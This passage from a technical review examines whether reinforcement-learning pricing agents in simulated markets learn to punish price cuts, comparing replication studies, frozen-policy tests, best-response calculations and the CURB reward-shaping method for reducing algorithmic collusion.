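A single forced cut can't establish deterrence, so Calvano and colleagues also computed each seller's optimal reply to its rival's fixed policy. Both sellers were playing optimally in 50.5% of the pairs. In the rest, at least one seller could have gained by switching to a different policy. The average gain available was only 0.2%, so the policies came close to fully deterring deviation.

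The behaviour also depended largely on which sellers had trained together. When the researchers matched trained sellers with new partners, the collusion index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. But the sellers were still learning, and the index regained most of that drop in less than a tenth of the original training time.

### How often later studies find a price war

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) kept the same demand but replaced the Q-table with soft actor-critic, an algorithm in which one neural network estimates the value of prices and another chooses them. The sellers could charge any price in a range, and each update also adjusted the estimates for similar prices, so training took 50,000 rounds instead of about a million. Frick trained 100 pairs of sellers and forced each seller in turn to cut its price for one round. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of these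 tests.

Frick then dropped the other 64% of runs from the study of punishment because the cut remained profitable in them, so the response did not deter it. All the retained runs show a price war followed by a gradual recovery, but the selection makes this almost inevitable. The forced price raises profit in the round of the cut, so the cut can lose money overall only if later profits fall. About 20% of the dropped runs also contained a price war, but it was too mild to make the cut unprofitable. Including these, a price war occurred in roughly half of all runs.

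*Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tinoco, Abeliuk and Ruiz del Solar, 2025) reports far fewer price wars. The sellers used neural networks called deep Q-networks, and their costs rose at random moments by amounts taken from real inflation data. Late in training, the researchers forced one seller to charge the competitive price and counted the run as punishing if the rival lowered its own price within five rounds. The rival did so in 2 of 50 runs and left its price unchanged in the other 48.

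Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, returned to Q-tables but let demand switch randomly between high and low, with both sellers seeing the current level before setting a price. When policies are fixed and demand is constant, a price cut can lead to only one sequence of prices, but random demand makes many sequences possible, and the same cut can pay off in some and lose money in others. In one of the pairs, a cut had an 18.75% chance of paying off. Ye therefore simulated each cut 1,000 times and averaged the results.

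Patient sellers, with a discount factor of 0.96, most often settled on one price for both demand levels. Cutting the price by the smallest possible step was profitable in 17% of tests at low demand and 31% at high demand. Less patient sellers, with a discount factor of 0.76, most often charged less when demand was high, and a cut was profitable about 55% of the time.

| Study | Learner | Result of the forced cut | Out of |
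|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Q-table | unprofitable in over 95% | 1,000 pairs |
| Frick | soft actor-critic | unprofitable in 36%, price war in roughly half | tests on both sellers in 100 pairs |
| Tinoco and colleagues | deep Q-network | rival's price fell in 4% | 50 pairs |
| Ye, patient sellers | Q-table | unprofitable in 83% (low demand) or 69% (high) | the 49% of 1,000 pairs with one constant price |
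| Ye, less patient sellers | Q-table | unprofitable in about 45% | the 495 of 1,000 pairs with lower prices at high demand |

### Why the results differ

The studies measure different things. A price drop within five rounds may be too small to deter anyone, and a cut can be unprofitable without any punishment. Frick found that 41% of cuts were unprofitable after only 10,000 rounds of training, a higher share than at the end. Prices were still close to the competitive level, so undercutting could gain little.

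The size of the cut can matter too. In one run that Frick examined closely, the sellers returned to high prices after a small cut, but after a large one they moved to a second resting point near the competitive price and stayed there.

Tinoco and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the original because they used deep Q-networks. The choice of algorithm can affect the result. Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, another widely used method, in the same market. It reached a collusion index above 0.8 within about 5,000 rounds by charging high prices unconditionally, without punishment.

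But the price grid offers a simpler explanation for the 48 unresponsive runs. Tinoco and colleagues also allowed 15 prices, but spread them from half of cost to three times cost, in steps of about 18% of cost, compared with about 4% in the original experiment. Most of their sellers settled on a markup of 57%. The next markup down on the grid was 39%, which is below the competitive markup of 47%. With the original demand parameters, a seller whose rival charges a 57% markup earns 0.262 by matching it, 0.249 by going one step lower and 0.220 by going one step higher. Both sellers charging a 57% markup is therefore a Nash equilibrium of a single round on this grid.

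These sellers had no reason to learn a threat, because they didn't need one to keep each other from undercutting. Their profits look collusive, with an index of about 0.3, because the grid contains no price close to the competitive one. (This calculation assumes a product quality of 2. The paper's parameter table lists 1, but at that value a 57% markup would earn less than the competitive profit, which contradicts the reported results.) By contrast, Calvano and colleagues still obtained an index of 0.70 when they used a finer grid, with 100 prices instead of 15.

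Random demand seems to matter less than whether the products are identical. Ye's sellers offer identical goods, so the cheaper one takes the whole market and undercutting is far more tempting. Even with constant demand, a cut was profitable in 21–24% of Ye's tests, compared with under 5% in the original experiment. With random demand, cuts were profitable less often when demand was low and more often when it was high, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. A changing set of competitors weakened punishment more than random demand did. When Calvano and colleagues let one seller enter and leave the market at random, punishments became mild and cuts were profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

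All four studies gave their sellers a memory of one round, so memory length can't explain the differences between them. The short memory does help explain why price cuts were so often profitable among Ye's less patient sellers. These sellers regularly charged the competitive price during high demand as part of normal play. With one round of memory, a seller can't distinguish a routine low price last round from a punishment, so the price war ends too soon to make the cut unprofitable.

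### How a trigger rule can arise in a Q-table

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, worked out mathematically which Q-values would make sellers punish. Their main results assume that

- any number of firms choose from a finite list of prices, remember the last round, and face constant demand and costs;
- a single round has a Nash equilibrium in which all firms charge the same price, p*, and there is another common price, pᶜ, at which every firm earns more;
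- firms explore until a fixed deadline, choosing prices with higher Q-values more often, and then always take the price with the highest Q-value;
- firms keep updating their Q-values after the deadline.

Prices stay at pᶜ forever if two conditions hold for every firm at the deadline. First, pᶜ has the firm's highest Q-value, both in the current state and after a round in which every firm charged pᶜ. Second, after such a round, no other price has a Q-value above π(pᶜ)/(1−γ), the firm's discounted profit from charging pᶜ forever.

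These conditions leave most of the table open, and the remaining entries determine how a firm responds to a cut. If pᶜ has the highest value in every situation, the firms never punish, and anyone could safely undercut them. If p* has the highest value in every situation except the one after joint pricing at pᶜ, the firms play grim trigger. This deters undercutting when the discount factor is at least (T−R)/(T−P), the threshold from the prisoner's dilemma, where T is now the best profit from undercutting, R the profit at pᶜ and P the profit at p*. The entries can also make any unilateral departure from pᶜ send prices down to p*, after which the firms raise them together one step at a time. This pattern comes closest to the price war and recovery that Calvano and colleagues observed.

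Chica and colleagues prove that firms starting with all Q-values at zero can lock in high prices without the punishing entries. This can happen if every firm chooses pᶜ throughout the exploration phase, because the value of undercutting stays at zero when nobody has tried it. With two firms and 15 prices, their lower bound on the probability of lock-in is at most about 1 in 50,000. The bound counts only one of the many possible routes to high prices, so it is a poor guide to how often lock-in happens. They do not show how likely learning is to produce the punishing entries.

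### What a price drop leaves open

A forced cut could make these locked-in firms lower their prices too, even though they have never learned to punish. The cut puts them in a state where every Q-value is still zero, so they choose among all prices at random. If pᶜ is near the top of the price list, the random choice will usually be lower. Calvano and colleagues' sellers explored far too much for their Q-values to still be zero after a cut, and other explanations fit their price war better.

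One explanation is that the rival makes its most profitable reply to the last price it saw. After a cut from 1.78 to 1.62, that reply would be about 1.54, almost exactly what the rival charged. This would also explain why the rival lowered its price after small cuts, since the best reply to 1.74 is about 1.59. But the best reply should vary with the size of the cut, falling to about 1.46 after a cut to 1.43. The rival instead charged about 1.55 after every cut from 1.78, so on average it was not just replying to the last price.

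Abreu's simple penal codes prescribe a response of constant size. We would also expect this response from sellers that have learned one profitable routine and charge lower prices whenever something takes them out of it. Calvano and colleagues report that sellers responded in much the same way whether one or both had left the usual prices, whereas Abreu's codes ignore joint deviations. This counts against Abreu's scheme, but the sellers could still be following a cruder trigger rule that reacts to any departure. A one-round cut would be unprofitable whether sellers were following such a rule or had been taken out of their routine, so forcing more of these cuts can't show which explanation is right.

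## Pricing agents re-tested with learning switched off

Once learning stops, two sellers with one round of memory are completely predictable, because the prices they set in one round determine the prices they set in the next. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used this to test more than the response to a forced price cut. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the market of Calvano and colleagues, froze the policies, and recorded how the sellers responded to price rises and to unfamiliar partners. They also computed each seller's most profitable deviation. They conclude that the sellers never learned a punishment scheme, even though the experiment reproduced the original price war almost exactly.

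### The price war replicates

Each pair trained for two million rounds, restarting from random prices every 10,000 rounds. The frozen sellers charged 1.775 on average, which gives a collusion index of 0.67. This looks lower than the original 0.85 because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compute the index from prices rather than profits. Two sellers both charging 1.775 would score about 0.87 on the profit scale.

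When one seller was forced to undercut for a round, its rival lowered its own price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs. The average drop was 0.30, which brought the rival's price to about the competitive level. In 1,006 pairs, both sellers then returned to their earlier behaviour. On average, the cut earned the forced seller an extra 0.035 immediately and cost it 0.208 in discounted profit afterwards. The cut was unprofitable overall in 946 pairs. In the other 78, the rival retaliated too mildly to cancel the gain.

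### A price rise sets off the same response

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level for a round. By the demand formula, this increases the profit of a rival that charges 1.78 from its usual 0.323 to 0.397 in that round. The rival still cut its price afterwards in 960 pairs, to about 1.51 on average.

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already found that price rises start price wars among these algorithms. They also found that the algorithms sometimes settle on outcomes worse for both sellers than competition, and penalise departures from those too.

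Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, reply that sellers who punish price rises are still genuinely colluding, since grim trigger also punishes them. But they find it puzzling that sellers with no understanding of the market would learn to do this purely by trial and error. The test is therefore evidence against a rule that specifically targets undercutting, but it doesn't show whether the sellers follow a cruder rule.

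### Why prices return to their old level

A pair of frozen sellers can be in only 225 situations, one for each combination of last prices. Wherever they start, they must eventually return to a situation they have already been in, and from then on they repeat the same cycle. (A constant pair of prices is a cycle of length one.) A pair could have several cycles and reach different ones from different starting points. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso followed all 225 starting points for every pair and found that in 914 pairs they all led to the same cycle. Calvano and colleagues had reported much the same for 92% of their pairs, and took it as a sign that the sellers had learned to restart cooperation.

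In these pairs prices return to their old level after any disturbance at all, so the return can't tell us whether the sellers treated the disturbance as an offence. To find out how much of this comes from training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the forced cut on 1,024 pairs of tables filled with random numbers:

| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Prices return after a forced cut | 99.2% of trials | 70.4% of trials |
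| Average rounds until they return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Average number of separate cycles | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Average share of situations that lead to the main cycle | 99.3% | 77.5% |

Prices usually return even when neither seller has learned anything. Training makes the return faster and more reliable.

But a single cycle doesn't rule out punishment either. Two Pavlov players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma return to mutual cooperation from any situation within two rounds, and with payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0 they also deter each other from defecting. Whether a pair deters deviation depends on how much the deviator earns before the pair returns to its cycle.

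Another test compared each seller's reaction to its rival's last price with the most profitable one-round reply. The average rank correlation was 0.18, where 1 means the two always rise together, and individual sellers ranged from −0.70 to 0.84. This low average is further evidence that the rival's price drop is not just a profitable reply to the last price it saw. It is weaker evidence about punishment, because a seller that met every departure with the same low price would not track the most profitable replies either.

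### Sellers that meet strangers

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested the frozen sellers against new opponents, including a hand-written grim-trigger seller. In each pairing with it, both sellers started at the high price, but 1,577 of the 2,048 trained sellers (77%) undercut the grim-trigger seller within four rounds, which permanently ended its cooperation.

The researchers infer that the sellers have no working model of their opponent, but a frozen table could hardly have one, since it can't learn and takes in only the last two prices. If a seller had settled on some other price with its own partner, the starting prices would be a departure from it, and a seller that had learned to punish departures might respond by cutting its price. The result does show that training had not taught most sellers to keep up a high price with anyone who offers it. Against nine hand-written opponents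 the collusion index averaged 0.155, and even an opponent that always charged the monopoly price raised it only to 0.22.

In the re-matching test, the index fell from 0.669 to 0.134 over 2,000 random pairings. That corresponds to roughly 0.2 in profits, which matches the initial drop that Calvano and colleagues saw when they re-matched sellers with learning left on. Because the frozen sellers couldn't learn, the later recovery in the original experiment must have come from new learning.

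The loss was just as large, with an index of 0.138, among sellers whose original pairs had settled on the same price. Two sellers that each charge 1.78 after a round in which both charged 1.78 would keep doing so if they started there. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso averaged over all 225 starting points, and from most of these the sellers have to return to the high price, which each had learned to do in a way that worked only with its original partner.

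Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) had earlier re-matched frozen sellers in a similar market with 20 prices, reported in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*. The sellers reached indices between 0.70 and 0.87 with their training partners, but played competitively on average with new partners, however long they continued. Two pairs that had settled on the same high price could have quite different price wars. One pair returned to the high price from every situation, while some disturbances left the other pair stuck away from it. A new pair made up of one seller from each could settle at several points, none of them the old high price.

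Eschenbaum and colleagues trained sellers that could see only their own last price. In the markets with higher costs, these sellers still learned to charge high prices, and the index hardly changed when they were paired with new partners. Of all the high prices, these carried over best, but no threat of punishment supported them, because a seller that can't see its rival's price can't respond to a price cut.

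### A cut that doesn't pay and a plan that does

A one-round price cut is only one of many ways to deviate, and testing only that one can be misleading. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) shows this with two sellers, A and B, that choose between a high price (1.93) and a low one (1.47). Both charge the high price unless B alone charged the low price in the previous round, in which case both charge the low price.

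If a tester forces B to cut its price, both sellers charge the low price in the next round and the high price after that. The cut is unprofitable at any discount factor above 0.27. This looks like punishment followed by forgiveness, but B never reacts when A cuts its price, so A could charge the low price forever and earn 0.368 per round instead of 0.338. For this pair, forcing each seller in turn to cut its price would reveal that B does not retaliate.

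With two prices there are only 256 possible pairs of policies, so den Boer and colleagues could check every one. The only equilibria were always-defect, grim trigger and Pavlov. Of 1,000 simulated pairs, about 43% ended in grim trigger or Pavlov and 53% in no equilibrium, although by the end both sellers were charging the high price about 75% of the time. With 15 prices the number of pairs has 530 digits, so checking them all is impossible.

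It is much easier to find the best reply to one particular frozen partner, which is what Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did. Let s be the last pair of prices and f(s) the price that the partner's table prescribes in that situation. If the seller charges p, it earns the profit π(p, f(s)), and (p, f(s)) becomes the next situation. The most that the seller can earn from s onwards is therefore

V(s) = max over p of [ π(p, f(s)) + 0.95 V(p, f(s)) ].

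A computer starts with any guess for the 225 values of V, applies the formula to all of them, and repeats this until they stop changing. The best plan is to charge the price that achieves the maximum in each situation. The best-response gain is V at the seller's usual prices minus the value of carrying on as before.

An invented example with three prices shows how such a plan can beat a single cut. The demand formula is the same as before, and both sellers normally charge 1.78. The rival follows this rule:

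| Prices last round | Rival's next price |
|---|---|
| Both charged 1.78, or both charged 1.62 | 1.78 |
| Rival charged 1.62, seller charged 1.78 | 1.97 |
| Anything else | 1.62 |

After a forced price cut, the seller following its learned policy charges 1.62 for one more round and then returns to 1.78. The table compares this with the best plan.

| Round | Single cut: seller's price, rival's price | Seller's profit | Best plan: seller's price, rival's price | Seller's profit |
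|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62, 1.78 | 0.355 | 1.62, 1.78 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 1.62, 1.62 | 0.279 | 1.78, 1.62 | 0.236 |
| 3 | 1.78, 1.78 | 0.323 | 1.62, 1.97 | 0.423 |
| 4 | 1.78, 1.78 | 0.323 | 1.78, 1.62 | 0.236 |
| 5 | 1.78, 1.78 | 0.323 | 1.62, 1.97 | 0.423 |
| Discounted total, all rounds | | 6.451 | | 6.567 |

Charging 1.78 throughout is worth 6.460, so the single cut loses money. The best plan is worth 6.567, or 1.7% more, even though the rival answers every undercut with its lowest price. The plan works because the rival charges too much when it comes out of the price war, and the seller then undercuts it again. If the seller stayed at 1.78 for one round before starting the plan, it would get 0.323 + 0.95 × 6.567 = 6.562, slightly less than by starting at once.

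Among the real pairs, the best plan raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. The median gain was 16.2% and the largest was 93.7%. No deviation was profitable for 124 of the 2,048 sellers, but this was true of both sellers in only one pair.

These gains are surprisingly large. If a rival stayed at 1.78 whatever happened, a seller could earn 0.355 instead of 0.323 by undercutting it in every round, a gain of only 10%. A seller in a typical pair would need to do better than that to gain 17.5%, so the best plans probably resemble the example, in which the seller steers its rival to unusually high prices and undercuts it there.

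### The conflict with the original equilibrium results

A gain of 17.5% seems to contradict the original study, where half the pairs were in equilibrium and sellers lost only 0.2% on average by not playing optimally. Calvano and colleagues concluded that there was "very little scope for exploiting the algorithms", no matter how clever the opponent.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that the original figure measures only what a seller could gain by departing once from its usual prices and then going back to its own policy. The original paper describes a comparison with the best response to the rival's strategy, which suggests a full optimisation. But it also says that the calculation involved solving linear equations. The formula for V contains a maximum, so it is linear only if the seller's later prices are already fixed, which supports the narrower reading.

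If that reading is right, the two sets of results are compatible. Calvano and colleagues report an average loss of 1.8% across all 225 situations, much higher than the loss at the usual prices. A plan that gained 1.8% of total value in every round would gain 36% over all rounds, because with a discount factor of 0.95, together they count as much as 20 first rounds. Small mistakes at unusual prices can therefore add up to a large gain for a seller that keeps returning to those prices.

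Training also accounts for part of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs under the original conditions, without restarts and until the policies were stable. The one-round price cut was unprofitable in all five, and the average best-response gain was 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to show whether longer training would reduce that gain further.

### How many pairs punish

The answer for the same 1,024 pairs depends almost entirely on the test:

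| Test | Pairs that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The rival lowers its price after a cut | 1,013 | 98.9% |
| The one-round cut is unprofitable | 946 | 92.4% |
| Neither seller has any profitable deviation | 1 | 0.1% |

The last test is strict because a pair fails if either seller could gain even 0.01%. More pairs would pass with a more lenient cut-off, but the median gain is 16.2%, so most sellers are far from fully deterred.

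Lopes de Moraes and De Losso define punishment as a response that enforces a prescribed path by making deviation unprofitable, and they find none. If punishment only has to make deviation less profitable, nearly all the sellers punish a one-round price cut. The researchers acknowledge that retaliation may stabilise prices against such simple deviations. Their results are strong evidence against full deterrence, but weaker evidence that the sellers learned nothing about retaliation.

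### What keeps prices high

If nearly every seller could gain by deviating, we need another explanation for why prices stay high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the sellers never try the profitable deviations once random pricing has faded, and so never correct their estimates of them. Economists call the result a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's beliefs about the others are correct in normal play but may be wrong outside it. The researchers have not proved this interpretation.

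*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows that learning errors can sustain cooperation even between agents that can't punish each other because they have no memory, such as two memoryless Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma.

1. An occasional random defection against a cooperating partner pays well, so one agent's estimate for defecting rises until it switches.
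2. Its partner soon finds that defecting is better for it too, and both now earn the low payoff of mutual defection.
3. Both keep defecting, so their estimates for defecting fall quickly. They rarely try cooperating, so those estimates stay near the high value from the earlier period.
4. Cooperating looks better again, and both return to it at about the same time.

The researchers call this spontaneous coupling. It disappears if the agents update their estimates for all actions at the same speed.

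But coupling doesn't explain the original pricing results well, since sellers that had no memory or cared little about future profits priced almost competitively. In their 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues repeated the comparison in a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and buyers willing to pay up to 2. Memoryless sellers that explored at random almost always ended at the lowest available price above cost, about 1.07. Patient sellers with one round of memory earned more than 80% of monopoly profits. Memoryless sellers did reach high prices when they started with very optimistic estimates and did not explore at random, which Calvano and colleagues call spurious collusion.

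These comparisons are the best evidence that retaliation matters. High prices appeared only when sellers could respond to each other and gave weight to future profits, at least when exploration was random and extensive. This is compatible with a large best-response gain if retaliation only has to deter the deviations that sellers try during training. Late in training, random exploration mostly produces one-round deviations, after which the seller returns to its own policy. In 92% of pairs, the sellers' responses make a one-round price cut unprofitable. A plan like the one in the example also requires good estimates for several unusual situations, which the sellers rarely visit by then.

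The low prices after a departure could also be left over from early training. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that while its rival still prices at random, a seller does best to charge about 1.58, whatever the last prices were. If sellers rarely revisit situations away from their usual prices, they may keep responding there in much the same way. This would explain why price rises and cuts of every size lead to similar responses, and 1.58 is close to the average of 1.55 in the original experiment. But the sellers of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso charged less, about 1.47 after a cut and 1.51 after a rise, so later training must have changed these responses too.

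Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested their own explanation by making the price grid finer while keeping training at two million rounds. They expected weaker coordination because the sellers would get less practice in each situation. The index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. But with 100 prices, each seller has a million values to estimate and can update each one only about twice. An index of 0.24 also corresponds to a price of 1.58, the best reply to random pricing. These sellers had probably learned little beyond that, so the experiment is better evidence about the effects of short training than about what sustains coordination between well-trained sellers. Calvano and colleagues obtained much higher prices on a 100-price grid when they let training run until the policies were stable.

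Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran all their frozen-policy tests on Q-tables in one market with a single discount factor. The argument that every pair must end in a cycle requires a finite number of situations, so it doesn't apply to neural networks that set continuous prices. Testers can still re-match such networks or force them to raise their prices. Finding the best response is harder. Without a finite table to solve, testers would have to train a new agent against the frozen one, and that agent might miss a profitable deviation.

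## Measuring retaliation during training and penalising it

The tests described so far examine policies after training. Sivachandran and Paleja instead look for retaliation while the agents are still learning. Their method, CURB (Collusion Unwinding via Reward shaping and Belief injection), scores each agent from 0 to 1 on how much its recent moves depend on whether the other agent has just defected, then subtracts a multiple of that score from the agent's reward. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, this brought prices down almost exactly to the competitive level, which suggests that retaliation had been keeping them high. But behaviour other than retaliation can also raise the score, and the subtraction may affect learning in other ways.

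### The retaliation signal

Total variation distance measures how much two probability distributions differ. For distributions P and Q over the same actions it is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|,

where the sum runs over all actions a. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. CURB's signal is the distance between an agent's moves in rounds just after its partner defected and its moves in rounds just after its partner cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma it is simply the difference between two probabilities:

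| Policy | Chance of cooperating after partner cooperated | Chance of cooperating after partner defected | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noisy tit-for-tat | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Reversed tit-for-tat | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This is Myerson's measure of a threat's deterrent value without the sign. In the pricing experiments, a filter restores the sign by counting the signal only when the agent's average price is lower after a defection.

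Another weakness with 15 prices is that the signal ignores how far apart they are. A seller that always responds to a cut by lowering its price from 1.78 to 1.74 has a signal of 1, and so does one that always drops to the competitive price.

The same policy can also produce very different signals, because the signal averages over the agent's own last move and Pavlov's response depends on that move. If all four outcomes of the previous round are equally common, Pavlov cooperates half the time after either move by its partner, so its signal is 0. If two Pavlov players usually cooperate, with rare random defections, the signal is about one third.

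### How large the signal must be

Sivachandran and Paleja prove that real punishment can't have an arbitrarily small signal. Suppose two agents follow a simple penal code that is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and its main path is not just a sequence of one-round Nash equilibria. Then for at least one deviation,

signal ≥ (1−γ) Δ / (r_max − r_min).

Here Δ is how much the deviator loses by being punished, which is the value of continuing on the main path minus the value of its punishment path. The denominator is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in a single round. The proof has three steps:

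1. Someone could gain by leaving the main path in at least one round. Since the code deters this, the punishment must cost the deviator something, so Δ is positive.
2. The punishment path is already the deviator's best reply to being punished. If it stubbornly kept cooperating instead, it would lose at least Δ.
3. The stubborn player's moves are the same as on the main path, so its whole loss comes from the change in the punisher's moves. A change of size TV can reduce its expected payoff by at most TV × (r_max − r_min) per round, or TV × (r_max − r_min)/(1−γ) in total. This must be at least Δ.

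In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 0, −1, −2 and −3 and γ = 0.9, cooperation is worth −10 and grim trigger's permanent punishment −20, so Δ = 10 and the bound is 0.1 × 10/3, or about 0.33. Grim trigger's actual signal is 1 when it switches from cooperation to punishment. Shorter punishments have a lower bound. Three rounds of mutual defection reduce the discounted return by 2.71, which gives a bound of only 0.09, although the punisher's moves change just as completely.

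The proof discounts inconsistently. Its deterrence condition has no γ in front of Δ, which is correct only if the values already discount the next round's payoff, but its later sum gives that payoff full weight. If that payoff is discounted throughout, Δ is 9 and the formula gives 0.30 instead of 0.33. The inconsistency is harmless here because the smaller number is still a valid lower bound.

The result shows that a penal code implies a signal above the bound, but other strategies can exceed the bound too. For example, a seller that always makes the most profitable one-round reply to its rival's last price can have a signal of 1 without deterring anything.

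### How CURB labels defections

Defection is one of the two moves in the prisoner's dilemma, but a pricing game needs a rule for which prices count as defection. CURB keeps the last 500 rounds and labels a price as a defection if it is below the seller's median price over those rounds. In games where sellers choose quantities, producing more than the median counts as defection.

These labels can be wrong about whether the other agent is actually punishing. If a share w₁ of the rounds after a labelled defection in fact belongs to normal cooperation, and a share w₂ of the rounds after labelled cooperation belongs to a punishment, then

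measured signal = (1 − w₁ − w₂) × true signal.

With 10% errors of each kind, a true signal of 1 is measured as 0.8. Long punishments create such errors. For example, if a grim-trigger agent's partner defects once, halfway through the window, and cooperates otherwise, the agent defects after nearly half of its partner's cooperative moves. Its signal is therefore only about 0.5. As the window moves on, the signal falls towards 0 even though the punishment continues.

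The median rule can also produce a signal when neither seller is responding to the other. If two sellers ignore each other, but both lower their fixed price from 1.78 to 1.62 with 200 rounds of the window left, CURB would label the last 200 prices as defections. Nearly every low price follows a low price and every high price follows a high one, so the signal is close to 1.

Chance alone can have a similar effect. Two sellers that choose among 15 prices at random would show an average signal of about 0.13 over 500 rounds, before the filter discards roughly half of these cases.

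If both sellers have settled on a constant price, no price is below the median, so CURB gets no signal even if a threat keeps them at that price. It therefore depends on random exploration to produce defections.

### What the penalty does to learning

CURB replaces each agent's reward r with r − λ × signal, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Sivachandran and Paleja's main theorem says that if λ is large enough, any penal code at which learning can come to rest must be trivial, with no punishment. The threshold is

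λ* = (r_max − r_min) / (bound − 2α),

where α is the largest permitted share of labelling errors of either kind. The argument compares a retaliating policy with one that always behaves as if its partner had cooperated. The second policy avoids the penalty, and above λ* the saving exceeds anything it could lose in ordinary payoffs.

But a Q-learner compares single moves instead, and the proof treats the penalty as the same for every move. The table shows the Q-values of a grim-trigger player facing another at γ = 0.9. With perfect labels, λ* is 9, so a penalty strength of 10 should rule out grim trigger.

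| What happened last round | Move | Value without penalty | Value with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | cooperate | −10 | −110 |
| Both cooperated | defect | −18 | −118 |
| Anything else | cooperate | −21 | −121 |
| Anything else | defect | −20 | −120 |

Every value falls by 100, so the best move in each situation stays the same and the learner keeps playing grim trigger. An unconditional cooperator would earn −10 here instead of −110, but the learner cannot discover this by comparing moves under a fixed penalty.

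The two standards have names in performative reinforcement learning, where rewards depend on the learner's own policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) calls a policy stable if it is the best reply to the rewards it has produced, and optimal if no other policy would do better once the rewards had adjusted to that other policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that repeatedly retraining under the current rewards aims only for a stable policy, which may not be optimal. In the example, grim trigger is stable but not optimal. The theorem's proof assumes that Q-learning reaches the optimum.

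The penalty may still work in practice because CURB recalculates the signal after every round. If the window contains only one defection, the agent's response to it determines the whole signal. In the price war traced earlier, the rival earned 0.254 by joining in and charging 1.55, instead of the 0.199 it would have earned by staying at 1.78. The gain is 16% of monopoly profit, or 0.16 in CURB's reward units. Joining in would also raise the signal from 0 to 1, which would immediately subtract λ from the rival's reward. A λ of 0.2 would therefore outweigh the immediate gain from retaliating, but 0.1 would not. This comparison is only a rough guide because it ignores later rounds.

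The penalty could also reduce collusion without discouraging retaliation in particular. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) shows that adding a constant to every reward is equivalent to changing the learner's starting Q-values. By the same logic, subtracting a constant makes untried moves look better than the agent's current ones. With λ = 0.2 and a steady signal of 0.5, the penalty lowers the value of the current policy by 2, while permanent monopoly profits are worth 20. Agents may therefore abandon high prices only because the penalty has made them try something else. A control that subtracted the same amount whether or not the agents retaliated could test this, but none of the reported experiments includes one.

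### Experiences of unpunished defection

Sivachandran and Paleja recognise that buyers could still pay too much even if a penalty eliminated retaliation. Each seller might keep charging the monopoly price whatever the other does. Neither would be punishing the other, so the signal would be 0.

CURB therefore also trains the agents on imaginary rounds. Every 100 real rounds, each agent learns from five imaginary ones in which it undercuts a cooperating rival and nobody retaliates. The reward is the profit that the demand formula gives for those prices. These updates continue after random exploration has almost stopped, so the agents keep learning from examples in which undercutting is profitable. The designer has to know the profit function to use this method, whereas ordinary Q-learning doesn't require it.

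### Results

Each condition had 20 training runs. Without CURB, two sellers with Q-tables charged about 1.82 and reached a profit-based collusion index of 0.88. With CURB at λ = 0.5, they charged about 1.47 and the index was 0.002.

| Game and learner | λ | Effect of CURB on collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Two sellers setting prices, Q-tables | 0.05 | almost none |
| | 0.1 | partial reduction |
| | 0.2 and 0.5 | index close to 0 |
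| Three sellers setting prices, Q-tables | 0.2 | partial reduction |
| | 0.5 | index close to 0 |
| Two sellers setting quantities, Q-tables | 0.5 | index of 0 |
| Two sellers setting prices, deep Q-networks | all strengths tested | substantial reduction |

In the first game, the change comes between 0.1 and 0.2, which matches the rough calculation above. Sivachandran and Paleja also replaced total variation distance with rescaled and unscaled versions of Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. At the same λ, total variation reduced collusion most and the unscaled divergence least. The rescaled divergence is never larger than the total variation distance, and the unscaled divergence is smaller still, so these results may simply reflect the size of the penalty.

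### The penalty that the theorem requires

All these values of λ are much smaller than the theorem requires. On the price grid that den Boer and colleagues set out, a seller's profit in one round ranges from about 0.09 to 0.43. In units of monopoly profit, the range is almost exactly 1. (CURB's grid must have been slightly different, because all its runs at λ = 0.5 put one seller at 1.4729, which isn't on the original grid. This hardly affects the calculation.) The bound on the signal can't exceed 1, so λ* can't be below about 1 even with perfect labels. Realistic punishments require much more:

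| Punishment | Lower bound on the signal | λ* with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent competitive pricing after monopoly pricing | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| Average price war measured by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | 0.03 | about 32 |

The second row uses their estimate that a price war costs the deviating seller 0.208 in discounted profit. A 10% labelling error rate raises the first threshold to about 7. For the price war, even a 2% error rate makes the denominator negative, so the theorem doesn't apply at any penalty strength.

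In the quantity game the payoff range is smaller, but permanent punishment would still require a λ of about 0.7, above the 0.5 that eliminated collusion there. The theorem also covers only two agents, so it doesn't apply to the runs with three. The experimental results therefore neither confirm the theorem nor are explained by it.

### Was retaliation keeping prices high?
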